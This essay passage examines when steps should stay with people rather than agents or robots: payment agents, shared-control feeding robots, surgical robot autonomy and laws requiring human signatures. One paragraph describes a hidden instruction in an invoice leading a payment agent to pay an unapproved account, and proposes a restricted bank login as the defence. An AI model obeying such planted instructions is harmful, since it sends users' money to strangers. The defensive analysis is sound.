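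Agents probably won't get better at making real payments on this schedule. METR's tasks are mostly software, and failing to finish a program is different from sending money to the wrong account. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also attributes longer horizons partly to models adapting better to their mistakes. This helps an agent that can rerun its program, but not one that has just made a payment it can't recover. Errors caused by attackers may not fall at the same rate either, because attackers can look for whatever still works.

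Progress also seems slower where the work requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matching an invoice to an order is easy to check, so the bookkeeper's advantage there may disappear soon. She may remain better for longer at deciding whether to withhold payment from a printer who did a poor job and risk losing him before the Christmas rush, because there is no established right answer to check her choice against. However, that is a decision rather than an action, and requiring her approval already leaves it to her.

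Better agents can improve human performance too. If an agent checks the bookkeeper's payments and catches 80% of her errors, the share of payments with an error falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The result is the same if an agent with a 0.5% error rate makes the payments and a second agent catches 80% of its errors, and this takes none of the bookkeeper's time. Having her make the payments is then worth the extra cost only if the two agents tend to miss the same things. A firm can test this by planting errors and counting how many get past each pair.

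Expected loss can therefore be a reason to give a step to a person for now and set a date to retest that choice, but not to reserve the step for a person permanently.

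## Physical contact and shared control of robots

A rule that only people may touch people seems more durable than one based on error rates, because a robot that feeds someone is still touching her no matter how few mistakes it makes. Whether the rule should last depends on what makes touch special, and its defenders may disagree about that.

Speed is one good reason not to rely on a supervisor with a stop button. A robot's fork moving at 10 cm a second travels 2.5 cm in the quarter of a second that a person needs to notice a problem and press the button. Speed is a weaker reason to have a person steer the fork, since her reactions are no faster with a joystick.

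Bodies are also hard to measure. Skin stretches, veins roll aside, and a fork blocks most of the view of a camera near someone's mouth. A carer feels much of this through her fingers, but a person steering a robot usually feels nothing, because few joysticks provide force feedback. Difficulty in sensing is therefore a stronger reason to have a person do the step by hand than to have a person steer the robot.

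Finally, people have a right to decide who touches them, where and how. A stranger who strokes someone's hair wrongs them even without injuring them. This right would be just as strong if robots were perfectly safe and their speed and sensing no longer mattered.

The claim isn't always a reason to prefer a human's touch, though. For *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with a man with quadriplegia who for a long time let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". A rule that only people may do tasks involving touch would have left him with an arrangement he disliked.

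### Blending two commands

A person who can't use her arms can still steer a robot's, with or without its help. In shared control, her commands and the robot's own commands jointly produce one movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, analysed this as a problem of arbitration between the two. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

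Here $u_h$ is the velocity the person commands, $u_r$ is the velocity the robot's software would choose, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share, from 0 to 1. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) instead uses $\alpha$ for the person's share.

Suppose a man who can't move his arms wants to pull up the blanket on his chest. He steers a robot arm with a joystick under his chin. The blanket's edge is 40 cm straight ahead of the gripper, and his phone is 30 cm to the right of that edge.

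The robot first has to infer which of the two he wants. A common method assumes that people head fairly directly for their goal. For each goal $g$, the software adds the distance travelled so far to the distance still to go, then subtracts the direct distance from the start. The result is the detour $D_g$. If both goals were equally likely at first, then

$$P(g) \propto e^{-\beta D_g}$$

where β reflects how directly people steer. Take β as 0.3 per centimetre. Once the man has moved the gripper 20 cm straight ahead, the detour is zero for the blanket and about 6 cm for the phone, which makes the blanket 86% likely.

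Next, the robot sets α, its share of control. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that raises α with the robot's confidence in the goal, up to 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control. The table uses an invented rule of this kind, α = 0.8(2P − 1), where P is the probability that the blanket is the goal. The last column adds a second rule, that α is zero within 5 cm of the man's body.

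| Distance to the blanket | Probability of the blanket | α set by confidence | α with contact reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm | 86% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 cm | 97% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 cm, then the grasp | 99% | 0.78 | 0 |

Blending the user's commands with the robot's helps him most while the arm is on its way to the blanket. If his chin slips when the arm is 10 cm from the blanket and he accidentally commands it to move sideways at 4 cm a second, it drifts at only 1 cm a second, because three quarters of the blended command comes from the robot.

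The same rule works against him near his chest, because the robot is most confident about the goal just before it arrives. He therefore has the least control when the gripper touches him. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that users often lose authority when the robot is confident about what they want. At α = 0.78, he would have to command more than three times the robot's speed in the opposite direction to hold the arm still. Pulling back would gradually lower the robot's confidence, but perhaps not soon enough. If he let go of the joystick, the arm would continue at 78% of the speed the robot had chosen, which is convenient in mid-air but alarming when the gripper is against his ribs.

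When contact is reserved for the user, the arm moves only as he commands over the last 5 cm and stops when he lets go, although the motors still supply the force. The grasp is a reserved phase because the rule depends on the gripper's position rather than the robot's confidence, so a better robot would not change it.

*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats this kind of switch as blending with a step function. A sudden step could surprise the operator, because the robot was supplying most of the movement a moment earlier. *BlenDAgger* (2026) smooths changes in α over time so that the operator can adjust, and starting to lower α at 10 cm could do the same here. BlenDAgger also gives the operator more control when the robot is uncertain or the two commands disagree, but it doesn't reserve any part of the task for the operator.

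Waiting for a confident guess also has a drawback, because the man gets no help at 40 cm even though both the blanket and the phone lie ahead of him. A robot can instead choose the movement that works best on average across the likely goals, which here is forward. This is a form of policy shaping, in which the person's input shapes the robot's command instead of being averaged with it. According to *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), users report feeling less comfortable with policy shaping even though it performs better in some situations.

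### Shared control in one man's home

In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a related rule for twelve days with a man who had no movement or feeling in his hands. Sleeves on his forearms picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists, and software turned these into commands for a wheeled robot with an arm. He used the robot for 11 tasks, including drinking, wiping his face and scratching his shoulder.

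When the user asked for help, the robot added its own command to his ($u = u_h + \alpha u_a$), but only to line the arm up with an object. He still controlled the approach and the grasp. On the drinking task, the standard deviation of completion times was 2.3 times as large when he steered alone as when the robot helped with alignment. The robot's help was therefore useful even though he controlled the phase that involved contact.

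Keeping that phase slowed reactions. To avoid acting on misread signals, the software sent a command only when at least 6 of its last 11 readings agreed, which took roughly 240 to 440 milliseconds. This rule and a related smoothing step cut false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% on his left side and from 8.3% to 0.5% on his right. But the delay also applied to a command to pull away from his face, and a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot.

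### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a boundary or guide that exists only in software. It constrains a robot's movement much as a ruler constrains a pencil. Some fixtures keep the robot out of a region, such as a box around someone's eyes. Others guide it along a path by splitting the person's command into a part along the path, $v_{\parallel}$, and a part across it, $v_{\perp}$:

$$v = v_{\parallel} + c\,v_{\perp}$$

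At c = 1 the person moves freely, and at c = 0 the robot behaves as if it were on a rail.

A fixture can also slow the robot gradually near a boundary. Yang and colleagues did this for their robot's wheels by multiplying its speed by

$$\mu = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d-d_0}{d_s}\right)\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the sensor to the obstacle, $d_0$ is the distance from the sensor to the robot's edge, and $d_s$ sets how early it slows down. The robot comes smoothly to a stop as the gap closes. The arm had no such protection, so the user had to judge its distance from his face by camera.

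A boundary like this can stay on during a phase reserved for a person, because it only blocks some of the movement she commands and never starts any. A rail is less clearly compatible with such a phase, because the person decides how fast to move but not where. Anyone who reserves contact for a person should therefore specify whether she must control the path or only the speed along it.

### The last few centimetres to the mouth

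Many feeding robots stop a set distance from the mouth and let the person lean in. For a robot, this is a nearly ideal way to hand back a step, because the person makes the contact directly, without a joystick or delay, and can refuse a bite by sitting still.

*Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that places food inside the mouth for people who can't lean forward to take it. The robot fed 13 people with various conditions. Its software examines the first 100 milliseconds of each contact to tell whether it is an accidental bump, a muscle spasm, the tongue pushing the fork or a bite. The robot yields to the force if a spasm throws the person's head forward, and it withdraws after a bite.

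A person with a joystick could not react that quickly, so handing her the controls during a spasm would probably make her less safe. But she still performs part of the step by touch. The robot gives way when she pushes the fork with her tongue, so she can steer it to where she wants the food.

A robot can also make the main movement and let the person adjust the final position. In *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2026), a robot carried the utensil to the mouth by itself, and participants could then adjust its position with a joystick. The participants were students without disabilities, so the study doesn't show whether people who need a feeding robot would find the adjustment worth the effort.

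### How much control users want

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot feed fruit from a fork to ten people with impaired mobility. In the version where the robot had the least autonomy, users chose how the fork pierced the fruit, and when and at what angle it approached the mouth. In three other versions, the robot made one of these choices itself, sometimes with a mistake the researchers had planned. Eight more people rated the versions from videos.

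The ratings did not differ significantly between levels of autonomy. With so few people, this shows only that no strong shared preference emerged, not that users are indifferent. Individuals did have preferences. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed.

On average, participants would tolerate failures in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. I would expect a bigger gap if they thought contact near the face was especially dangerous, but the robot's mistakes in the experiment were mild and it recovered after one try.

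The robot carried out the movement in every version, so the experiment compared who makes the selection and did not test whether users would want to control the last few centimetres themselves. They would be unlikely to want to control the whole movement. One participant, who had access to an arm with no autonomy, said that steering one piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, while trials in the experiment averaged a minute and a half.

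### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues later took a feeding robot to the home of another man with quadriplegia, a co-author, who ate ten meals with it over five days. In six of the meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth on its own. In some lighting it repeatedly located his face incorrectly, and he didn't want it "nearing my eyes", so he steered the fork himself. This took many commands until he found a starting position from which he could bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button to move a single joint.

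He might never have taken over if face detection had been better, so his choice is evidence for letting users take over, but not for reserving the contact phase for them.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) compared more directly what happens when different people need different kinds of contact. Two care recipients, who were also co-authors, each used a feeding robot for three meals at home. One, who has multiple sclerosis, leaned in for her bites. The other has a spinal cord injury and very little neck movement, and needed the food placed inside his mouth. The robot succeeded in 37 of 40 transfers to the first and 33 of 36 to the second. Both said the robot gave them more control and independence than their professional caregivers did. Researchers had to intervene 18 times, mostly because of hardware and network faults.

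The largest recent trial tested a simpler machine, a commercial feeder that delivers food when the user presses a switch. In *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026), 15 people, six of them children, used it for a week in homes, schools and clinics. Their average feeding impairment fell from 3.80 to 0.60 on a scale where 4 is complete impairment, and nobody reported an injury or other adverse event. The manufacturer ran the trial and devised the scale, which nobody has validated. Using such a device was also almost bound to improve a score for self-feeding.

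Results were worse in hospital. The robot in *RAF-HI* fed two inpatients with spinal cord injuries, and 159 of 182 transfers of food to the mouth succeeded (87%). But researchers intervened 36 times in eight meals, and both patients found the robot demanding and hard to use.

### Limits on force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deals with contact mainly by limiting force. Its specification for industrial robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066, sets a limit for each part of the body. A robot may press on the back or shoulders with up to 210 newtons but on the face with only 65, about the weight of a 6.6 kg object. Under the specification, designers should also prevent contact with the face where they reasonably can, but a feeding robot can't do its job without that contact.

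Feeding robots use much lower limits. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops if it meets more than 1 newton of force while approaching the face, about the weight of a 100 g object. Even 1 newton can still cause harm in some cases, because if it all rests on one square millimetre of a fork's tip, the pressure is 100 newtons per square centimetre, close to the ISO limit of 110 for the face. So the fork's shape and softness matter as much as the force. For the man who needed food placed inside his mouth, Jenamani and colleagues used a silicone fork in a holder designed to snap under excessive force and leave only the fork's tip behind.

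These limits apply to the robot regardless of who commands it. If a robot arm pushes a fork into a man's cheek, the bruise is the same whether he or the robot was steering. The standard treats contact as a risk of injury and gives no reason for a person to perform the step.

It is often unclear which rules cover a particular robot. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, warn that healthcare robots often fall between medical-device law and ISO's standard for personal care robots. For example, the United States regulates the feeding robot Obi3 as a medical device, while the developers of FEAST, another feeding robot, followed the personal care standard.

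### Needles and massage

A robot that draws blood has to break the skin, so limiting its force cannot make the contact harmless. Few patients can take their own blood, so reserving the step for a human would usually mean giving it to a nurse. If the robot finds the vein at the first attempt more often than the nurse does, the risk of injury is a reason to let the robot do it. The robot also needs to withdraw the needle quickly by itself if the patient jerks her arm, because a nurse watching with a stop button would be too slow to help.

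Because the patient has a claim over her own body, the clinic has a reason to let a nurse insert the needle if she prefers that, even if the nurse misses more veins than the robot. Other people's discomfort with machines is not a reason to refuse her the robot if she is happy with it.

A general rule about touch is harder to apply to massage, because a massage robot can't do its job if a person has to handle all physical contact. The client's agreement at the start isn't enough, since pressure that feels pleasant on one shoulder may hurt on the other. She needs to be able to adjust the pressure and stop the robot immediately at any point in the session, but she doesn't need to steer it. Some clients value human touch, which a robot can't provide however safe it becomes. That is a good reason for them to book a masseur, but not for forbidding the robot to everyone else.

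### Injury risk and consent without contact

Physical contact is a poor guide to whether a robot's action is dangerous or needs consent. A robot that brushes a man's sleeve while passing him a cup does him no harm. Carrying boiling water over his lap requires far more care, even if the robot never touches him. He also has every right to object if it holds a fork just in front of his eye without touching him.

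When the concern is injury, contact matters only as a sign that someone could be hurt, and the question is again whether the person or the robot makes fewer and less serious mistakes. When a robot feeds someone, the answer can differ between steps of the same meal, because the person may be better at deciding when she is ready for a bite, while the robot may be better at yielding to a spasm.

Consent is a separate reason to involve a human, but it usually requires permission and a reliable way to withdraw it, rather than a human to perform the step. The permission has to come from the person being touched, who may not be the person operating the robot. Robots that infer permission can get it wrong. One FEAST user changed the signal for a bite from the standard open mouth to a mouth held open for longer, because he didn't want the fork to approach whenever he spoke. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes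 wearable sensors that estimate when someone wants a bite, with a threshold that the user sets. A lower threshold would mean less waiting but more unwanted approaches by the fork.

Consent can create a reserved step in the strict sense if someone insists on making the contact herself or having a particular person do it. Her refusal holds however skilled the robot is. But she can change her mind at any time, and a designer who reserved the step for every user would override the choice that consent is meant to protect.

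The case for a fixed rule is strongest for people who can't easily use a prompt or a stop button. Three of the children in Fairman's trial had Rett syndrome, which usually takes away speech and purposeful use of the hands. A child who can lean forward can accept a spoon that stops short of her mouth, or turn away from it. Stopping there by default protects her ability to refuse, even if a robot could put the food in her mouth just as safely. It doesn't protect a child who can neither lean nor signal, who needs someone beside her who can recognise when she doesn't want any more.

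## How surgical robots divide an operation

Surgery combines three of the grounds for reserving a step for a human. A surgeon can't put back bone she has removed, a small error can disable or kill the patient, and the work happens inside someone's body. Yet in some operations, including routine laser eye surgery, the surgeon plans the cut, positions the patient and then watches a machine make it. These three grounds are therefore not enough to keep an act in human hands.

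### Grading the robots

For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 and graded the 49 they found on a five-level scale. At level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. A level 2 robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and a level 3 robot can also generate a plan for the individual patient. A level 4 robot would need very little supervision and a level 5 robot none. The researchers put 42 robots at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher.

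The FDA has since cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, both in December 2025, according to MedTech Dive. BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) reports that the Ottava was authorised in July. All three work much like the da Vinci, a competitor whose instruments move only as the surgeon directs from a console. Adding them would put 45 of 52 robots at level 1, almost the same share as before. The FDA has also cleared other robots, so this count is incomplete. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still relied on the figures to 2023.

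The FDA's preferred term for surgical robots hardly fits the higher levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues explain that the agency prefers "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. Kelly reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) that the agency used nearly the same term in September for 50 pages of draft guidance to manufacturers. But the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a workshop on 2 and 3 December about robots that can act autonomously or under remote control.

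Levels are a poor guide to who carries out which step, partly because experts grade the same machine differently. Lee and colleagues put the AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, at level 2, while *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of level 3. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) counts bone milling as level 4. The three papers largely agree on what the machines do. Going through the operation phase by phase is a better way to find out which steps a surgeon keeps.

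### Planning, setting up and cutting

The TSolution One, the bone-milling robot in Lee and colleagues' list, prepares hips and knees for artificial joints. Its software drafts a plan fitted to the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon validates it. Surgeons who use the AquaBeam do more of the planning themselves, using a camera and an ultrasound image of the prostate to define the area to remove and the angle and depth of the jet. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the treatment parameters. In all three cases, a person settles which tissue to remove before the machine starts removing it.

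The machine then has to locate that tissue. The plan for a hip operation is based on a scan, so the surgeon registers the anatomy by matching points on the real bone to the same points in the scan. This gives the robot the bone's position on the operating table. An eye surgeon docks the eye, attaching it to the laser so that it stays in place. With the AquaBeam, the surgeon lines up the instrument with the ultrasound image.

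The machine removes tissue only after that. The TSolution One mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The AquaBeam's jet can't operate outside the limits the surgeon drew, which work much like the virtual fixtures on assistive robots. In laser eye surgery, one laser cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue beneath it, both in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues describe the same pattern in radiosurgery, where a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises.

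The surgeon does the set-up and approves the cut, which the robot makes. The roles are reversed when a payment step is reserved for a bookkeeper. Her agent does the set-up, and she makes the payment, which can't be undone.

Surgeons don't generally work this way. According to the descriptions in Lee and colleagues' table, only three of the 49 robots remove tissue by themselves: the TSolution One, the AquaBeam and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. (The table doesn't include eye lasers.) The Mona Lisa, a level 3 robot, divides the work more like the bookkeeper's agent does. It proposes where to take samples from a prostate, then positions a needle guide and a stopper that limits the needle's depth. The urologist pushes the needle in, but the machine has already fixed the needle's path and depth, so she adds little judgement by performing the step.

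### Why the machine makes the cut

Once a surgeon has approved the shape of a cavity and registered the bone, she has few decisions left to make. The remaining work is to follow a surface accurately with steady force, which Fitts's group listed in 1951 among the things machines do better than people. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites clinical studies in which knee robots placed implants more accurately than surgeons using conventional cutting guides, with fewer badly aligned joints. Most of these robots guide the surgeon's saw or follow a planned path, and the surgeon supervises throughout.

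Dentistry offers a closer comparison, because dentists divide the same drilling step in several ways. Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, describe four arrangements for placing a dental implant:

| Arrangement | Who brings the drill to the site | Who drills |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without a robot | Dentist | Dentist, freehand, with a live display of the drill's position |
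| Level 1 robot | Dentist | Dentist, while the robot's arm restricts the movement |
| Level 2 robot, semi-active | Dentist | Robot |
| Level 2 robot, active | Robot, on a path the dentist has defined | Robot |

Navigation and most of these robots both rely on a digital plan, tracking and registration, so comparing them mainly tests whether a person or a robot should hold the drill. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues report that robots have already placed implants in thousands of documented cases and dozens of clinical trials, with unprecedented accuracy in the pooled results. An accurately placed implant won't necessarily last longer, and these robots are still far from routine use. But the evidence comes from drilling permanent holes in living patients, and it favours the robots for that step.

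The last row of the table also shows that people don't always do the set-up. An active robot moves to the tooth socket on its own, so the dentist only plans the operation, does the registration and supervises.

A more precise machine makes those contributions more important. Suppose that registration puts the bone slightly out of place and the cut then strays slightly from the plan. If the two errors are independent, their typical sizes combine as

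$$e=\sqrt{e_{\text{registration}}^2+e_{\text{cut}}^2}$$

In an invented example with a registration error of 1 mm, a surgeon whose hand strays by 1.5 mm produces a total error of about 1.8 mm, while a robot that strays by 0.3 mm produces 1.04 mm. Even a perfect robot could only reduce the total to 1 mm, so nearly all the robot's remaining error comes from registration. If the registration is wrong by a centimetre, the robot will precisely mill the wrong part of the bone. The surgeon can catch this error by touching a known landmark with a tracked probe and checking that the screen shows the probe in the same place, which helps the patient more than holding the cutter would.

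The same reasoning suggests that a bookkeeper should spend her effort on confirming the printer's account details and could let the agent send the payment. But an invoice agent reads documents that strangers wrote, and if it has full access to the bank, an instruction hidden in one of them can make it pay someone she never approved. The AquaBeam doesn't face this risk, because a patient's tissue can't contain instructions to cut outside the planned contours. Surgeons can safely approve a cut in advance partly because the machine can do little else. A payment agent would need a similar limit, such as a bank login that only lets it pay accounts the bookkeeper has confirmed.

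### A robot that chooses its own movements

The machines above follow a plan, but the system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns from demonstrations and decides what to do next as it goes. It performs part of a gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy). Before the gallbladder can come out, someone has to close and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood.

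Two models control the robot in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. Every three seconds, the high-level model takes the five latest images from the main camera and produces an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, produces a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The low-level model receives either the instruction or the correction, along with images from the main camera and the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

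*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. They also misplaced the instruments on purpose and recorded how to recover.

Each tube in a gallbladder operation can be cut only once, so the assistants rehearsed with clips that didn't lock and stopped before the scissors closed. They made the real cut only on the last repetition. For the other repetitions, the team later used a simple calculation to add the closing of the scissors to the data. The movement that can't be undone was apparently the easiest part of the task to describe, while the difficult part was getting the scissors to the right place.

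The phase has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder once, places three clips on each of two tubes, cuts both tubes, and returns an instrument to its starting position eight times. It completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered before. In a preliminary comparison, it moved less than an expert surgeon and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer.

Eight successes are impressive but don't establish a low failure rate. A system that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all eight.

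The ability to recover from errors matters a great deal over 17 tasks. If a robot had a 97% chance of completing each one and couldn't correct a failure, it would finish them all only about 60% of the time. The project page for *SRT-H* shows the robot recovering from three errors: the gripper misses the gallbladder, the clip applier overshoots, and the clip applier goes around both tubes instead of one. In all three cases, the robot could still correct itself because it hadn't yet clipped or cut the wrong thing, whereas it couldn't have repaired a severed duct.

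### What people still did for it

Kim and colleagues describe their robot as operating without human intervention, but it paused for people to load clips and change instruments. In the sequence Hansen and colleagues describe, it would pause seven times per operation, four times to have the clip applier reloaded and three to have it swapped with the scissors.

People did the work in these pauses because the robot couldn't. None of the grounds for reserving a step explains the pauses, since anyone can remove a clip before the robot uses it, and loading one doesn't involve touching the patient. Other researchers want to automate this kind of help. Khanna and colleagues describe a European project whose two-armed robot acts as a surgical assistant, handing over and receiving needles. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* suggests that the university's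 humanoid robot, which surgeons steer when it performs surgery, could also fetch tools and clean up afterwards.

The most important human work came earlier, when people prepared the gallbladders for the recordings by separating the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue until both were clearly visible. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety and use it to avoid cutting the wrong tube, such as the main bile duct. The team also excluded about 10% of the gallbladders for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The remaining gallbladders had two separable tubes, which the robot's instructions call "left" and "right".

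The safety of the cut depends on identifying the structures correctly, and people had done most of that before the robot's phase began. SRT-H still leaves more decisions to the robot than the TSolution One does. The surgeon approves a cavity for the TSolution One, but she doesn't approve a path for each clip with SRT-H, which chooses its own movements within the phase.

### Suturing and living patients

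An earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), stays closer to planned surgery. It sews soft tissue, including the two ends of a bowel. According to Khanna and colleagues, it uses near-infrared markers to find where to stitch and to track how the tissue shifts. It also synchronises its movements with breathing and measures the tension in the thread. The surgeon chooses a stitching plan and can change it before the robot carries it out. In living pigs, its results were comparable to manual keyhole surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* makes the stronger claim that early demonstrations of supervised suturing matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency.

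Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* notes that the older system, STAR, needed specially marked tissue, a tightly controlled setting and a rigid plan. SRT-H needs no markers and adapts as it works, but Kim and colleagues tested it only on organs outside the body. STAR is therefore better evidence that a robot can operate on living tissue, and SRT-H that one can make its own choices. Neither shows that a robot can do both in a patient.

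Learned systems have started to close this gap in animals. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* reports that the Chinese company Shanghai MedBot used an autonomous system to operate on a live pig, which required it to handle blood flow and movement. The company said the system still needed safety testing and wasn't approved for use on people.

Most 2026 trials in people involve robots that follow a plan, such as those in dentistry. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review published in January, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. The cataract robot Polaris uses software that analyses images of the eye to guide its arms safely, but a surgeon still operates it. MedTech Dive reports that Uday Devgan performed its first operation on a patient, and he praised the control it gave him. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* predicts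 that improving software will allow more automation, so this division of the work may not last.

### Tissue that moves or bleeds

Khanna and colleagues point out that most of the more autonomous robots on the US market work on hard tissue and do simpler manipulation than keyhole surgery requires. Bone keeps its shape while a robot mills it, but bowel slides, stretches and bleeds. Perhaps surgeons can leave the cut to a robot only when the tissue is rigid.

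These robots need a plan that still fits the tissue when they reach it. The tissue doesn't have to be rigid, since the prostate and the cornea are both soft. It can be held still, or the robot can track it and move the plan with it. Docking keeps the eye still, and the ultrasound image shows the surgeon where the prostate is. The ARTAS iX adjusts when the patient moves, and STAR follows the bowel as the animal breathes.

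Rigid tissue alone may not make a learned system perform better. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 21 complete knee operations to generate its own cutting movements instead of following a fixed path. In seven trials on an artificial knee, it averaged a success rate of 86% over six standard cuts, even though the material was solid, nothing bled, and the software prevented it from cutting before it had aligned the tool. A surgeon would need a much better record before letting it choose how to cut a patient's bone.

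The objection is stronger where the surgeon has to cut to find out what to cut next. When she separates the gallbladder's duct from the surrounding tissue, she may not know exactly where the duct runs until she uncovers it. Each snip reveals where the next one should go, so there is no complete plan to approve. She could approve the snips one at a time, but deciding whether a snip is safe probably takes about as long as making it. She would then save almost no time and might approve some of the machine's mistakes.

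This explains the 42 robots under continuous surgeon control better than irreversibility or touch does, since milling bone is no less permanent than cutting tissue. It gives the surgeon a reason to make the cuts herself only as long as she chooses them better than a machine would.

No one has yet shown in a patient that a robot chooses such cuts better than a surgeon. Kim and colleagues found that SRT-H still performed well when they added red dye to imitate blood, but dye doesn't keep flowing and hide the duct again. If an artery bled in a patient, the supervising surgeon might have to take over within seconds, with the same disadvantages as a driver who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car. Khanna and colleagues want surgeons to train for such takeovers and worry that supervising robots will erode surgeons' skills.

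*The robotic PIANO* recommends that developers declare, for each automated function, the conditions it needs, how it can fail, how it hands over control and who is accountable for supervising it. For SRT-H as tested, those conditions would include two separable tubes that someone has already exposed, in an organ that neither bleeds nor moves with breathing.

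## Steps the law requires a person to take

A surgeon who supervises a bone-milling robot can be responsible for the operation even though the robot makes the cut. Legal accountability is therefore a reason to hand a step back to a human only if the law requires the human to perform the step, not just to answer for it.

Laws keep people involved in three ways. Some allow only a person to perform an act, such as signing a declaration. These laws reserve execution, one of the four functions inside a step, and they are the only ones that oblige an agent to hand a step back. Others reserve selection by requiring a person to make a decision, but let a machine carry it out. Many simply make someone liable for the result, no matter who or what acted. These reserve neither function, so an agent can comply with them without stopping.

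### Signatures and certifications

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) accepts electronic signatures, which patent attorneys can enter by typing their names between two slashes. An AI agent could type the same characters, but the law firm Mintz (2024) quotes USPTO guidance that requires people to enter their own signatures and forbids AI tools from doing it for them.

Approval doesn't satisfy this rule. Even if an attorney reads a filing carefully and tells her agent to sign it, the agent may not sign. According to Manatt's *New Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice Before USPTO*, she can't delegate the signature to another person either, such as her secretary. The office wants evidence that one particular person vouches for the document, much as a website uses a CAPTCHA to check that a person is there. The rule would therefore apply even if agents made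 fewer mistakes than people.

An agent can still do most of the work. Manatt says it can complete forms, find information on websites and upload documents. However, only people can hold accounts on the office's filing system.

Signing is also a professional certification. Wolf Greenfield's *USPTO Guidance on Use of AI-Based Tools in Practice* explains that under 37 CFR 11.18(b), anyone who presents a paper to the USPTO certifies that what she states from her own knowledge is true and that she believes the rest. Applicants must also disclose any earlier patents and publications they know of that might count against their invention. JD Supra's *Key Points from the USPTO's New Guidance on AI Use* quotes the office's view that whoever signs the disclosure form certifies that she has reviewed every document on it. If an agent lists sixty documents and the attorney needs ten minutes for each, she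 has ten hours of reading to do before she can sign.

An agent that completes the form and leaves her only the signature has therefore handed back too little. She could sign in person, as the rule requires, and still make a false certification. The agent needs to stop early enough for her to do the reading, and to give her the documents as well as its summaries. Reserving acts like this for people also has some practical support, since Köbis and colleagues found that people were more honest when they made a report themselves than when a machine made it for them.

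### Decisions about treatment, therapy and credit

Under *California SB 1120* (2024), which covers health insurers, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Proskauer, a law firm, quotes another clause that bars insurers from using AI tools to "deny, delay or modify" care on those grounds. Once a physician has refused a request, these clauses don't prevent software from recording the refusal and sending the letter.

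Approving care isn't on that list. The bill also leaves judgements of medical necessity to clinicians as a general rule, but an insurer can probably let software approve some requests that it couldn't let software refuse. This difference makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. Including delay matters because an agent that stops for a physician but leaves the request in a queue nobody reads can do the same harm as one that refuses.

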